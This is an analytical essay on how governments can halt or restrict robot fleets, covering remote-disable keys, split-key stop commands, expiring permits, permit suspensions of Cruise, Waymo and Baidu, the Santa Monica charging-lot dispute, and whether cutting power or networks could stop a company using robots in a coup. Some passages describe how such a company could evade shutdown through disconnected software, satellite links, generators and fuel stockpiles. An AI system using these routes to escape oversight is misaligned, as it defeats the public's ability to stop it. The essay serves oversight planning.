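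The company would then need another connection or robots that can work without one. It could use Wi-Fi at its depots to give each car a list of trips and collect the results when the car returned. This would suit deliveries between fixed points much better than a taxi service, and engineers would first have to change the rule that makes a disconnected car stop. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have responded to lost links by flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. A robotaxi company has had little reason to prepare such workarounds, so its first attempt might take weeks or months.

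### Satellite links

A satellite link lets a robot bypass the local mobile network. The robot needs an antenna with a view of the sky, which tunnels and tall buildings block, but a patchy link might be enough for dispatch and occasional advice. If the satellite operator is in another country, local officials can't send police to its control center.

Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, that Starlink terminals were working on its territory without permission. Starlink is the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The agency's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran in 2023 and 2024, but Iranians continued to use the service. A government can also jam satellite signals or search for the antennas, though jamming covers a limited area and can disrupt other users.

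Brazil had more leverage because Starlink did business there. In August 2024 the country's supreme court ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which Elon Musk also controlled. Starlink first told the regulator it wouldn't comply until the court unfroze its Brazilian accounts, but it complied within days. A foreign satellite operator with customers, money and a license in a country therefore has a lot to lose by keeping a banned fleet connected.

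A satellite operator can usually cut off individual customers. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. The operator and the government of the country where it is based therefore have power over any fleet that depends on its satellites. For Starlink this is the US government, which already has authority over American fleets but would be a hostile foreign government to a fleet in Iran.

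### Who holds the key to remote disabling

Makers can often stop a connected machine through the same channel they use for updates and diagnostics. To prevent strangers from doing so, well-designed machines accept only commands with a valid digital signature. The maker creates the signature with a secret key, and the machine checks it with a matching public key. Someone who takes a machine apart may find the public key, but can't use it to sign commands to other machines.

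In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, according to CNN. Trackers showed that some of them had traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The combine harvesters wouldn't start there because someone with access to the system had locked them remotely.

The account came mainly from one Ukrainian businessman, who also said that the people holding the machines were looking for experts to bypass the lock and that the parts alone would be valuable. A remote lock may therefore only delay someone who has the machine, time and skilled help. The lock also worked in this case because Deere and its dealer were on the victims' side, so Ukraine's government didn't need to force anyone to use it. A government that wanted to stop a robot company's own fleet would be asking the company, which holds the keys,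 to disable its own robots.

Buyers may not know that a maker has this power. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't interfere. It found that Yutong could reach the bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and run diagnostics. This included access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter also tested an older bus from the Dutch maker VDL and found that it couldn't receive updates this way.

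Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, and Yutong couldn't drive one remotely. Yutong said that it followed local laws and used the data for maintenance and improvements. Still, the tests show that ordinary maintenance access can let a manufacturer stop a bus without anyone adding a special switch. Ruter said that an operator could remove this access by taking out the SIM card, which would disconnect the bus. But it preferred to keep the updates and planned ways to inspect them before they reached the vehicle.

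The company with remote access to a robot fleet may be its operator or the robots' maker. Zeekr builds Waymo's Ojai vans, but Waymo says they arrive without the carmaker's communications equipment and that it installs its own. If so, anyone who wants the vans stopped remotely would have to approach Waymo, and China couldn't stop them by ordering Zeekr to do so. With other robots, the maker may be able to stop machines that belong to hundreds of customers.

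A government without its own key can try to obtain the maker's credentials or, more easily, its cooperation. In 2009 General Motors' OnStar service began slowing stolen cars at the request of police, who first had to confirm the theft and see the vehicle. The company then sent a command that gradually reduced the car's engine power. Owners could opt out of the service.

Credentials are harder to seize than a building. A careful company keeps its signing keys in devices that won't export them and may require several employees to approve a command. It may also keep copies of the keys in other countries. Police who raid a data center can switch off the servers, which would halt any robots that need them. But they probably couldn't send a valid command without the keys and people who understand the system. If the company kept control of another site, it could also tell the robots to stop accepting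 any seized keys.

### Should governments have their own stop command?

A law could give the authorities their own means of shutting down a fleet. The shutdown receivers that the RAND paper discusses as protection against hijackers would also work against an owner who refused to cooperate, provided the owner couldn't disconnect them or change the software that responds to them. They could make a stop much faster, because officials wouldn't have to find the right manager, argue about an order or close several depots at once. Officials could also limit the stop to one district.

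The main objection to a command that can halt every robot is that attackers could try to hijack it. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued against proposals for "kill switches" in its products, saying they would help hackers and hostile countries. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, since Chinese customers might avoid chips that the United States could switch off, but the point about hackers also applies to robots. The Wuhan outage left passengers stuck on an elevated road, and traffic ran into some of the cars. An attacker who stopped 20,000 robotaxis at rush hour could do more damage than a government that left a misbehaving fleet running for another day.

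Remote updates already create some of this risk, because an attacker with a maker's signing keys could stop its fleet. A government command would add another set of keys and more people with access. If the law required the same system in every company's robots, one flaw might expose all of them.

Governments could also abuse a power to stop robots. Russian officials justified the Moscow shutdown as a security measure, and the drone attacks give that claim some support. But OSW describes the shutdowns as part of an effort to cut citizens off from independent information. The public often can't check which motive matters more. A government with a stop command for robots might strand people on their way to a protest or halt the deliveries of a company whose owner supports the opposition.

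Splitting the key reduces both dangers. A regulator, a court and an independent safety body could each hold one part, with any two able to authorize a stop. A thief with one part couldn't stop the fleet, and no single body could block a stop by refusing. This gives less protection in a country where the government controls all three. The command could also be limited to making robots finish a safe maneuver and park, which would avoid some of what happened in Wuhan.

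A fleet can even be stopped without a command. Suppose each robot needs a signed permission that lasts 24 hours and requests a new one when 12 hours remain, so that every robot always has between 12 and 24 hours left. If the authorities stop renewing permissions, the first robots stop after 12 hours, half have stopped after 18 and all have stopped after 24. Cutting the robots off from the authorities would not help the company, because the robots need the renewals to keep running. A server failure shorter than 12 hours would not stop any robots.

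If permissions last one hour and renew after half an hour, the whole fleet would stop within an hour of renewals ending, but a permission server failure of that length would also stop it. The right length depends on the robot. For delivery robots and robotaxis, a day is probably short enough, since police can deal with a few dangerous vehicles in the meantime. A large force of robots that could do serious harm within hours would need shorter permissions and very reliable servers. Robots that care for hospital patients may need an exemption or a human replacement on call, because stopping them could kill people.

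## How have governments stopped or restricted robot fleets so far?

Governments have restricted robot fleets without a stop command of their own, in most cases by changing the permits that allow a company's cars to drive. In those cases the company obeyed within about a day. When the city of Santa Monica instead tried to close two of Waymo's charging lots at night, Waymo refused, and over the next ten months the lots closed at night for less than three weeks.

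The best-documented cases all involve robotaxis. They differ in what the government acted on, which legal power it used, how soon its decision had an effect and how much it needed the company's cooperation.

### Cruise loses its permits

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether those cars may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one was in a collision with a fire truck, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

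The DMV could formally penalize Cruise only by suspending or revoking a permit, which would have ended the driverless service. It negotiated instead, and Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet. On October 2 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

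Cruise took its driverless cars off California's roads at once. Two days later it also stopped driverless service in other states, where the DMV had no authority. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and in late 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding the service. The suspension probably wasn't the only reason, because Cruise had also cost General Motors billions of dollars.

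The DMV did all this without acting directly on any car, depot or charger. But removing a whole fleet is too severe a penalty for most faults. In October 2021, a test car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a small rounding error, which caused the software to register the car as being in the wrong place and shut itself down. Pony.ai corrected the code right away, and the investigators saw no need to keep the three affected cars off the road permanently. The DMV reinstated the permit by late 2022, but only for cars with a safety driver.

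### Narrower restrictions in 2026

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that let the DMV restrict part of a company's service. The DMV can now cap the number of cars in an area, close certain areas or types of road to them, limit their speed or hours, keep them parked in bad weather, or require a person on board. To get a restriction lifted, a company must send the DMV data on how it has fixed the problem.

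In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway police slow down all lanes. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the company's corrections were evidently not enough. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the new restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. It took effect on November 11, within days of the incidents, and remains in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

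Waymo went further than the order required by also stopping freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that tests with trained specialists on board continue. As with Cruise, one state's decision changed a company's service in states that hadn't ordered anything. A company that hopes to expand has good reason to worry about what other regulators and future passengers think of it, which probably gives a single state more influence than its legal authority alone would.

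The 2026 rules also give local emergency officials a power of their own, called emergency geofencing. Geofencing means drawing a boundary on a digital map that vehicles must respect. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it works as follows:

1. An official sends the company an electronic message that marks an area as closed.
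2. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave that area.
3. Cars inside drive out, and no others may enter until the incident is over.
4. If cars violate the closure, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

The two minutes cover only the company's instruction to its cars. A car that has to drive a mile to get out needs four more minutes at an average of 15 miles per hour, and a car stuck in a jam can't leave at all. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, a geofence might have kept more Waymos from entering the dark streets, but it wouldn't have freed those already waiting for an answer.

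Other provisions should help with cars that are stuck. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice link at the car. This addresses the long holds that dispatchers faced during the blackout. Companies must also give first responders access to manual override systems and instructions for immobilizing cars that have them. A firefighter who can move a stopped robotaxi by hand doesn't need to wait for a remote operator, but has to walk up to each car, which would be slow for a hundred cars spread across a city.

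### China stops issuing permits

Baidu halted rides across Wuhan on April 1, 2026, the day after its robotaxis stopped in traffic there. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the service was suspended while local authorities investigated, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It is unclear whether officials ordered the halt or Baidu made the decision itself.

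The national freeze followed in April. Apparently without a public announcement, three agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. Meanwhile, companies received no new permits for level 4 cars, the class that includes robotaxis. They couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Cars that already had permits could keep driving, and Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their services in China were running normally.

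A permit freeze limits a fleet's growth, so its effect depends on how fast the company is growing. If Waymo added cars at a constant pace to reach its planned 20,000 by the end of 2027, a three-month freeze on new cars would keep about 3,400 off the road. For a government worried about what a fleet could become, a freeze might be a precaution that causes little disruption, because nobody loses an existing service.

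China has since gradually lifted the freeze. Regulators finished their review in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, where the local government had also lowered the barriers to entry. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). A Volkswagen joint venture received a permit the same month, but only for level 3 tests, so we can infer little from it about a freeze on level 4.

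Baidu waited longer than its competitors. The safety review had taken hundreds of its cars off Wuhan's streets, and some of those that returned in July had safety drivers. The rides available to customers in August were in outlying districts with simpler traffic, FintecDaily reports, and people in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

Officials had economic reasons to end the freeze. Bloomberg interpreted the new permits as a sign that China was again prioritizing advanced technology in its competition with the United States. Regulators had also stopped approvals in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work, and resumed them within months. The companies complied both times, so the government could easily have kept the restrictions, but it chose to let the industry grow.

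### The charging lots in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica dispute is the only one of these cases in which a government tried to cut off physical infrastructure that a fleet relies on. In November 2024, Waymo began using two lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway to charge cars that serve greater Los Angeles. The charging company Voltera runs the lots on land owned by a third company, according to *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* in SMDP, the local daily newspaper. Neighbors soon complained about beeping from reversing cars, humming, flashing lights, alley traffic and workers talking at night. One neighbor compared it in court documents to living "next door to a spaceship", according to Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026).

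In November 2025, the Santa Monica city council voted 6–0 to order the Waymo charging lots to stop operating between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. It declared them a public nuisance, a legal term for an activity that unreasonably interferes with the community's health or comfort. The council directed its order at Voltera, according to *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station* (Ferris, 2026). The city also wrote to Waymo, demanding that the nighttime work stop from the day after the council meeting, according to a Los Angeles Times report excerpted in Briefly's *Santa Monica orders Waymo to stop noisy overnight operations at charging stations*.

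The lots stayed open at night. Waymo argued that the city had misunderstood what its permits allowed, and on December 17 it sued for a ruling that the work was lawful. A week later, the city countersued and asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would keep the lots closed at night until the trial.

The court took seven months to grant one. At a hearing in April 2026, Waymo's lawyers asked for more time to collect evidence, and the judge moved the decision to July, according to The Samohi, a student newspaper. *Judge Denies Santa Monica Landlord a Spot in Waymo Litigation* (2026) reports that in June a judge refused to let the lots' landlord join the case as a defendant to fight the city's attempt to close them. Both the landlord and Voltera had a profitable tenant or customer to protect.

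On July 27, Judge Bradley Phillips granted the injunction. He found it reasonably probable that the city would win at trial, because the efforts to reduce the noise, lights and traffic hadn't removed the nuisance. He also found that the residents were suffering more than Waymo would under the injunction. He noted that Waymo could still offer rides in Santa Monica at night with cars it had charged and serviced during the day.

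The arithmetic supports this finding. If a full charge lasts about 22 hours in normal service, a car that is full at 11 p.m. uses roughly a third of its charge by 6 a.m. The closure would still have taken away 7 of every 24 hours of charging at the two lots and moved some of the work into the day, when more people want rides. But Waymo had over 900 cars in the Los Angeles region and other places to charge them, so the injunction would have hindered the fleet without stopping it, even if it had lasted.

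Waymo said it was disappointed but would comply. It argued that the order might limit rides between midnight and 4 a.m., which it found in its own research to be the most dangerous hours on the road. It also cited city data showing that 22 percent of serious crashes involving pedestrians in Los Angeles happen between 9 p.m. and midnight. That figure only weakly supports its argument, since the lots could stay open until 11 p.m. Waymo also blamed some of the disturbance on people who honked horns late at night and used smoke detectors to imitate the cars' noise.

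Waymo then asked Phillips to suspend his order, arguing that the lots were "a vital charging hub" and that losing them had already done sweeping harm. He refused on August 7, noting that the request relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement that appeared to be hearsay, according to *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026). Waymo went to the Court of Appeal four days later. On August 14 that court temporarily suspended the injunction before hearing the city's side, and Waymo planned to resume night work that evening, according to SMDP's *Waymo wins temporary appeal* (2026). The injunction had applied for 18 nights.

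In September the Court of Appeal extended the suspension of the injunction until it decides Waymo's appeal. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes this as overturning the injunction, but the text it quotes only suspends it. The trial court's findings still stand, and the nuisance claim has not yet gone to trial. Waymo can operate the lots around the clock until one of the courts rules otherwise.

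The judge's reasoning suggests that such injunctions may be hard to use as a chokepoint. Courts weigh the harm to both sides before a trial, so a city can most easily win an order that lets the fleet keep operating. Phillips granted this one partly because the cars could manage without the lots at night. If closing the lots had threatened to halt the whole Los Angeles service, the city would have had a harder case, at least for a complaint about noise.

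### City and state powers

Santa Monica couldn't have banned the cars, but it could act against the charging lots because California's cities control land use and nuisances. The city said it did not oppose robotaxis, and it has since adopted rules for how charging sites can operate near homes, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026).

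San Francisco has tried for years to influence state permits for driverless cars. When the state commission approved Waymo's service in 2023 with no limit on the number of cars, the city asked it to suspend the decision while the city sought a new hearing. Waymo has since expanded its service. Mayor Daniel Lurie's letter to the state after the gridlock of July 4, 2026, could draw attention to the issue, but he has little authority over the technology even in his own city, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

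The city can make it harder for Waymo to build, as when its supervisors refused to let the company convert a warehouse beside its depot. Such refusals work slowly and only against new sites. They also depend on neighboring cities doing the same, because a robotaxi can charge across the city line. Culver City, a few miles from Santa Monica, considered a 45-day moratorium on new fleet facilities in August 2026. The measure failed after two council members voted for it, one voted against it because he thought it bad for business, and the mayor abstained, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026).

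Emergency geofencing changes this division of authority a little. A local official can now clear robotaxis from a neighborhood during a fire without asking the DMV, but only until the emergency ends. Local officials see the problems on their streets, but they still have to persuade a state agency to impose any permanent restriction.

China also divides authority between cities, which issue many of the permits, and national ministries, which could stop every city from issuing them. A company that had lost favor with the national government therefore couldn't simply move to a friendlier city, as a robotaxi company might move between American states.

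### How quickly the interventions took effect

| Intervention | What the government acted on | Legal power | Time from decision to effect | Did it need the company's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise suspension, October 2023 | Permission to drive without a human | State vehicle permits | Same day | Yes; Cruise complied |
| Waymo freeway ban, November 2026 | Permission to use one type of road | Restriction on state permits | Same day | Yes; Waymo complied |
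| Emergency geofencing, 2026 rules | Access to a marked area | Directive from local emergency officials | Two minutes for the company's instruction, then driving time | Yes |
| Baidu's halt in Wuhan, April 2026 | The whole local service | Unclear | By the next day | Yes; Baidu stopped |
| China's permit freeze, 2026 | Permission for new cars, tests and cities | Control over new permits | Immediate for new permits, none for cars already permitted | Only in not adding cars without permission |
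| Santa Monica council order, November 2025 | Nighttime use of two charging lots | City's power over nuisances | No effect | Yes; Waymo refused |
| Santa Monica injunction, July 2026 | Nighttime use of two charging lots | Court order | Almost at once, for 18 nights | Yes; Waymo said it would comply |

Orders take effect quickly once a company accepts them, but officials have taken much longer to decide on them. In the Cruise case, officials acted 22 days after the crash. In Santa Monica, residents complained for about a year before the council voted, and getting the injunction took another eight months. Wuhan was the fastest case, whoever decided on the halt, probably because a hundred robotaxis standing in traffic left little to investigate.

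D is also shorter when officials can use a mild measure. The DMV could act within days against Waymo's freeway driving because it could leave the rest of the service running. In 2023 it had to choose between an informal deal and a complete shutdown, and it ordered the shutdown only after someone was badly hurt. But the freeway case also looks slow if measured from the incidents in May, almost six months before the ban in November. In between, Waymo tried corrections that left cars driving into construction zones.

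### Powers that need the company's obedience and powers that don't

With permits, geofencing directives and injunctions, officials tell the company what to do, and its staff and software move the cars. This makes these powers fast. One message to Waymo could bring all 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region back to their depots, while police would have to find them one at a time. If the company ignores the message, nothing happens to the cars until someone uses another power.

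The system for reporting traffic violations relies even more on companies' obedience. California's police can now issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company has to send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly points out that officers don't have to send the DMV a copy and that the notices carry no specified penalty. If a company didn't forward its notices, the DMV might not find out for some time.

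Other powers don't require the company to do anything.

| Power | Who carries it out | Does it work without the company's obedience? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending or narrowing a permit | The company | No |
| Emergency geofencing | The company | No |
| Injunction | The company, under threat of court penalties | No |
| Manual override | An officer at the car | Yes, if the car has a working override |
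| Disconnecting a depot's power | The utility | Yes, if the utility obeys |
| Closing a site | Police at the gates | Yes |
| Blocking roads | Police with vehicles or barriers | Yes |
| Towing cars away | Tow crews, with police if needed | Yes |

Some of these measures work only if someone else complies. A utility would probably disconnect a depot if a court ordered it to. But a supplier can side with its customer, at least while the legal question is open, as Voltera did in Santa Monica.

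A road closure may not stop driverless cars if it relies on them to recognize it. In 2023, activists immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which worked because the software was cautious. But in 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones that the company wanted them to avoid. Engineers could also make a car ignore a cone. A truck parked across a depot's exit blocks the cars regardless of their software, but each exit requires a truck and a crew.

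No government in these cases used such physical powers against a whole fleet. Tow crews have removed stalled robotaxis to clear a road, but Waymo wanted those cars moved too. Santa Monica went to court after months of talks and mediation, though it could have sent police to the Broadway lots on the night after the council's vote or tried to have their power cut off. A city that shuts a business by force and then loses in court may have to pay for the damage, so lawyers would normally advise waiting for a judge.

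Waymo came closest to defiance in November 2025, when it refused to obey the council. But it was also asking a court to decide who was right, and it promised to obey when the court ruled against it. Cruise accepted its suspension, and the Chinese companies followed their regulators. These cases show how fast an order works on a company that accepts the authority of courts and regulators. Police have never had to keep a robotaxi depot closed against its operator's will, so there is no record of how many officers that would take or how long the cars outside would keep driving.

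## Would cutting these supports work against a company that resisted?

A state that cut the power to a hostile company's depots could probably defeat a plan that needed the robots for weeks, but not one that needed them for less than a day. A charged fleet can finish a short action on the energy it already carries. The success of a longer action depends on whether officials agree to act, and whether the company finds substitutes for that power faster than they can close them off.

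### The timing condition

Let A be the time the company needs to reach its aim, counted from its first hostile act, and C the time it takes to carry out a cut. As before, D is the officials' decision time and T is the fleet's running time. The cut works only if

D + C + T < A

The fleet must also stay stopped, which depends on how soon the company can replace the support.

Suppose a company lends its fleet to politicians who want to replace the government, and they need the robots for 12 hours. Officials take 6 hours to decide to cut the depots' power and another 3 to do it. Fully charged robotaxis can then run for about 20 more hours, so the fleet stops about 29 hours after the start, 17 hours too late. A faster decision wouldn't help, because the robotaxis can run for longer than 12 hours on their batteries alone. It could help against humanoids with five-hour batteries. If they recharged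 just before the cut, they would stop after 14 hours, 2 hours too late. If officials decided in 3 hours instead of 6, the humanoids would stop after 11 hours, an hour before the politicians had finished.

Suppose the company's robots occupy a port, which the company must hold for 30 days to get what it wants. If officials take 3 days to decide and 1 day to cut the power, and the robots run for 1 more day, the occupation ends on day 5. By parking nine tenths of its fleet, the company could keep the rest running for about nine days after the cut, until day 13, which is still less than half the time it needs. But if it also started generators ten days after the cut, on day 14, the fleet would stand still for only one day. The state would then have to shut down the generators or cut off their fuel as well.

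| Support that officials cut | Running time afterwards | Would it stop a 12-hour action? | Would it stop a 30-day occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | Minutes, if the robots still stop when they lose contact | Yes, if officials act within hours | Yes, unless the company changes the software or finds another link |
| Remote operators | Hours to a day or so | Perhaps | Only until the company replaces them |
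| Depot power | Up to about 20 hours for robotaxis | No | Yes, if officials also block substitutes |
| Skilled technicians | Weeks | No | Perhaps, near the end |
| Spare parts | Months | No | No |

The network is the only one of these supports that officials could cut with much chance of stopping a short action. But a company planning such an action would have a strong reason to change its software beforehand so that the robots kept working without a connection.

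### How long coups take

A coup can be over before a charged robotaxi needs to recharge. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded. Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers try to guess which side will win and then join it, so the plotters mainly need to look as if they have already won. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh said that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and less bloody the coup is.

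Failed attempts can also be short. In June 2024, Bolivian troops tried to storm the presidential palace in La Paz and failed within hours (Chin and Wright, 2024, *Can Bolivia Ever Escape the Coup Trap?*). The Turkish attempt of July 2016 was over by the next morning (DW, 2016, *Coup failure*). Singh titled his chapter on the Soviet attempt of 1991 "Three Days That Changed the World". In Tokyo in February 1936, defeating a group of rebel officers also took three days, partly because the generals wanted to avoid violence in the city center (Orbach, 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). These well-known cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate an average length.

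Plotters also have to keep the power they take. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, because the period just after an attempt is often uncertain. Other researchers use seven days. A company might therefore need its robots for a day or two to take power and for another week or more to keep it. Cutting off the robots' electricity would probably come too late to stop the takeover but could still matter in the following week.

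By then, however, the plotters might control the police and give orders to the utilities. The workers who run those utilities could still refuse. In March 1920, during the Kapp Putsch, rebel troops occupied Berlin and most of the German government fled. Before leaving, some ministers called a general strike. It began the next day, involved up to 12 million workers and stopped Berlin's gas, water and electricity. The putsch collapsed four days after it began. Most civil servants had also refused to work with the new rulers, so the strike may not have been the only cause. Such a strike would be harder to repeat in a country where machines run the power stations.

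All of this evidence comes from coups in which soldiers took part, and Albrecht and colleagues exclude attempts led by people outside the military. A company would have to win over some of the same officers and officials, or be able to ignore them. No company has taken over a modern state with robots, so these durations are only a rough guide.

### When a support is a chokepoint

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in international finance and communications. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states can use global networks to coerce others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) uses the term to mean exploiting a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". One way to do this is to cut an opponent off from a hub, a point in the network that many others depend on.

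SWIFT, a messaging service with headquarters near Brussels, is such a hub. Banks use it to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries, so a bank without access would struggle to do business abroad.

Farrell and Newman's argument implies four conditions for using a hub as a chokepoint:

1. One hub or a few hubs carry most of the traffic.
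2. Users can't easily go around them.
3. The state has physical or legal authority over the hubs, or can get the states that do to cooperate.
4. The state has laws and agencies that can order the cut, and it can withstand opposition at home.

The United States is home to many of the internet's most important companies and has used this to gather intelligence. But Farrell and Newman argue that it lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. A government may likewise have robot depots on its territory but no law that lets it close them quickly.

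| Support | Few hubs? | Hard to go around? | Within the state's authority? | Can it order a cut quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot power | Four to six sites in a mid-sized city | For days or weeks | Yes | Perhaps in an emergency; ordinary nuisance cases take months |
| Mobile network | Three national carriers in the United States | Yes, for robots that need a constant connection | Yes | Depends on the country's emergency laws |
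| Remote operators | A few offices | No, if the company can hire elsewhere | Often only in part | At home, perhaps; abroad, only with help |
| Tires and brake pads | No | No | Only in part | Hardly |
| Advanced chips | A few factories | Yes | For most states, no | Export controls can work, but running robots don't need new chips |

Depots are easier to replace than SWIFT, and to that extent they are weaker chokepoints. A robotaxi company can open a new depot without persuading anyone else to move. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT, because a rival service is of little use until many other banks switch to it. Like SWIFT, the mobile network is hard to replace, because no robot company could build its own nationwide network within weeks.

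Fuel can be a chokepoint in one place and not in another. Farrell and Newman point out that the international oil market has too many sources for anyone to control it from a single point. In 1944 Germany couldn't buy on that market, and its fuel supply proved much easier to cut than its supply of ball bearings.

### Ball bearings and oil in the Second World War

In 1943, Allied planners thought ball bearings were a chokepoint in German industry. Aircraft, tanks and most other machines need them to reduce friction between moving parts, and plants near Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) used captured records and interviews with German officials to assess the effects of Allied raids on the plants.

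The first raid, by 200 American bombers on August 17, severely damaged the plants. In September, Schweinfurt produced 35 percent of what it had made before. If the other plants kept producing as usual, Germany lost about a third of its total output:

0.5 × (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.33

A stock equal to one month's normal output would therefore have covered the loss for three months.

In the second raid, on October 14, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers. They couldn't sustain such losses and didn't attack Schweinfurt again for four months. Meanwhile, the German government appointed an official who could requisition whatever workers and materials the industry needed, and it spread production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. Many machine tools had survived in the ruined buildings. By autumn 1944, production had returned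 to its earlier level, despite further attacks. The survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later said that continuous attacks on the bearing industry would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Nobody can check that estimate, but the campaign against synthetic fuel, which began in May 1944, shows how much repeated attacks could achieve. Monthly production fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. At Leuna, the largest plant, thousands of workers restored part of the production about ten days after the first raid, and in July they twice did so within three days, but over 22 attacks the plant averaged 9 percent of its capacity. Germany struggled to disperse these huge, complex plants, and its fuel stocks were almost gone within six months. In early 1945, a shortage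 of fuel immobilized 1,200 German tanks massed against the Soviet army at the Vistula.

A company can move the work of robotaxi depots elsewhere, just as the work of the bearing plants could be moved, and probably much more easily because there are substitutes for depot chargers. But a fleet's batteries hold only about a day's charge, whereas German industry had time to adjust to the loss of bearings.

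The company would also be in a worse position than the German bearing industry, which had its government's full support. It would need land, fuel and equipment from suppliers whom the state could order to refuse. A government can also keep a depot on its own territory closed every day, whereas the bombers took four months to return to the bearing plants. Officials would still have to close substitutes as they appeared, much as the bombers returned to Leuna after each repair.

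The survey includes a warning that its findings may not hold in other circumstances. Closing a gate is very different from bombing a factory, but stocks, substitutes and the chance to move elsewhere should matter in both cases.

### Spare sites and stored power

A company that expects a conflict can stockpile supplies, which might let it outlast the cut. A month's diesel for the 1,200 robotaxis around San Francisco would be about 290,000 gallons, or 32 tanker loads, which a large company could easily afford.

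The timing condition still applies, because reserves raise T only by a limited amount unless the company can refill them. Fuel tanks and generators on that scale would also be hard to hide, and a robotaxi business that bought them for every city would have to explain why. Officials could treat the purchases as a warning and start planning earlier, which would reduce D. But the warning would be ambiguous, because ordinary companies also buy backup power for blackouts.

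Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. Farrell and Newman describe how the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers, which apparently led China to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. A government that closed depots over every minor dispute would give companies the same reason to build up reserves. It would do better to close depots only in response to a serious threat and use permits for everything else.

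### Supports in several countries

A fleet's operators, chips and servers may be abroad, but a state needs to be able to cut only one essential support, such as local power or the local mobile network.

Foreign governments could add pressure by cutting the supports they control, but they would first have to agree. According to Farrell and Newman, the European Union has been able to control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. Foreign help may also come too late if the action is short. *Electoral Reversals*, a study of elections after coups, argues that outside forces may be unable to intervene in time to prevent a takeover, although they can influence whether elections follow.

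A foreign government might also help the company. It could keep servers running that the local state wanted shut down, or threaten trade sanctions if officials interfered with the depots. A small country that depended on a foreign company's robots would find this pressure hard to resist, even if every charger were inside its borders.
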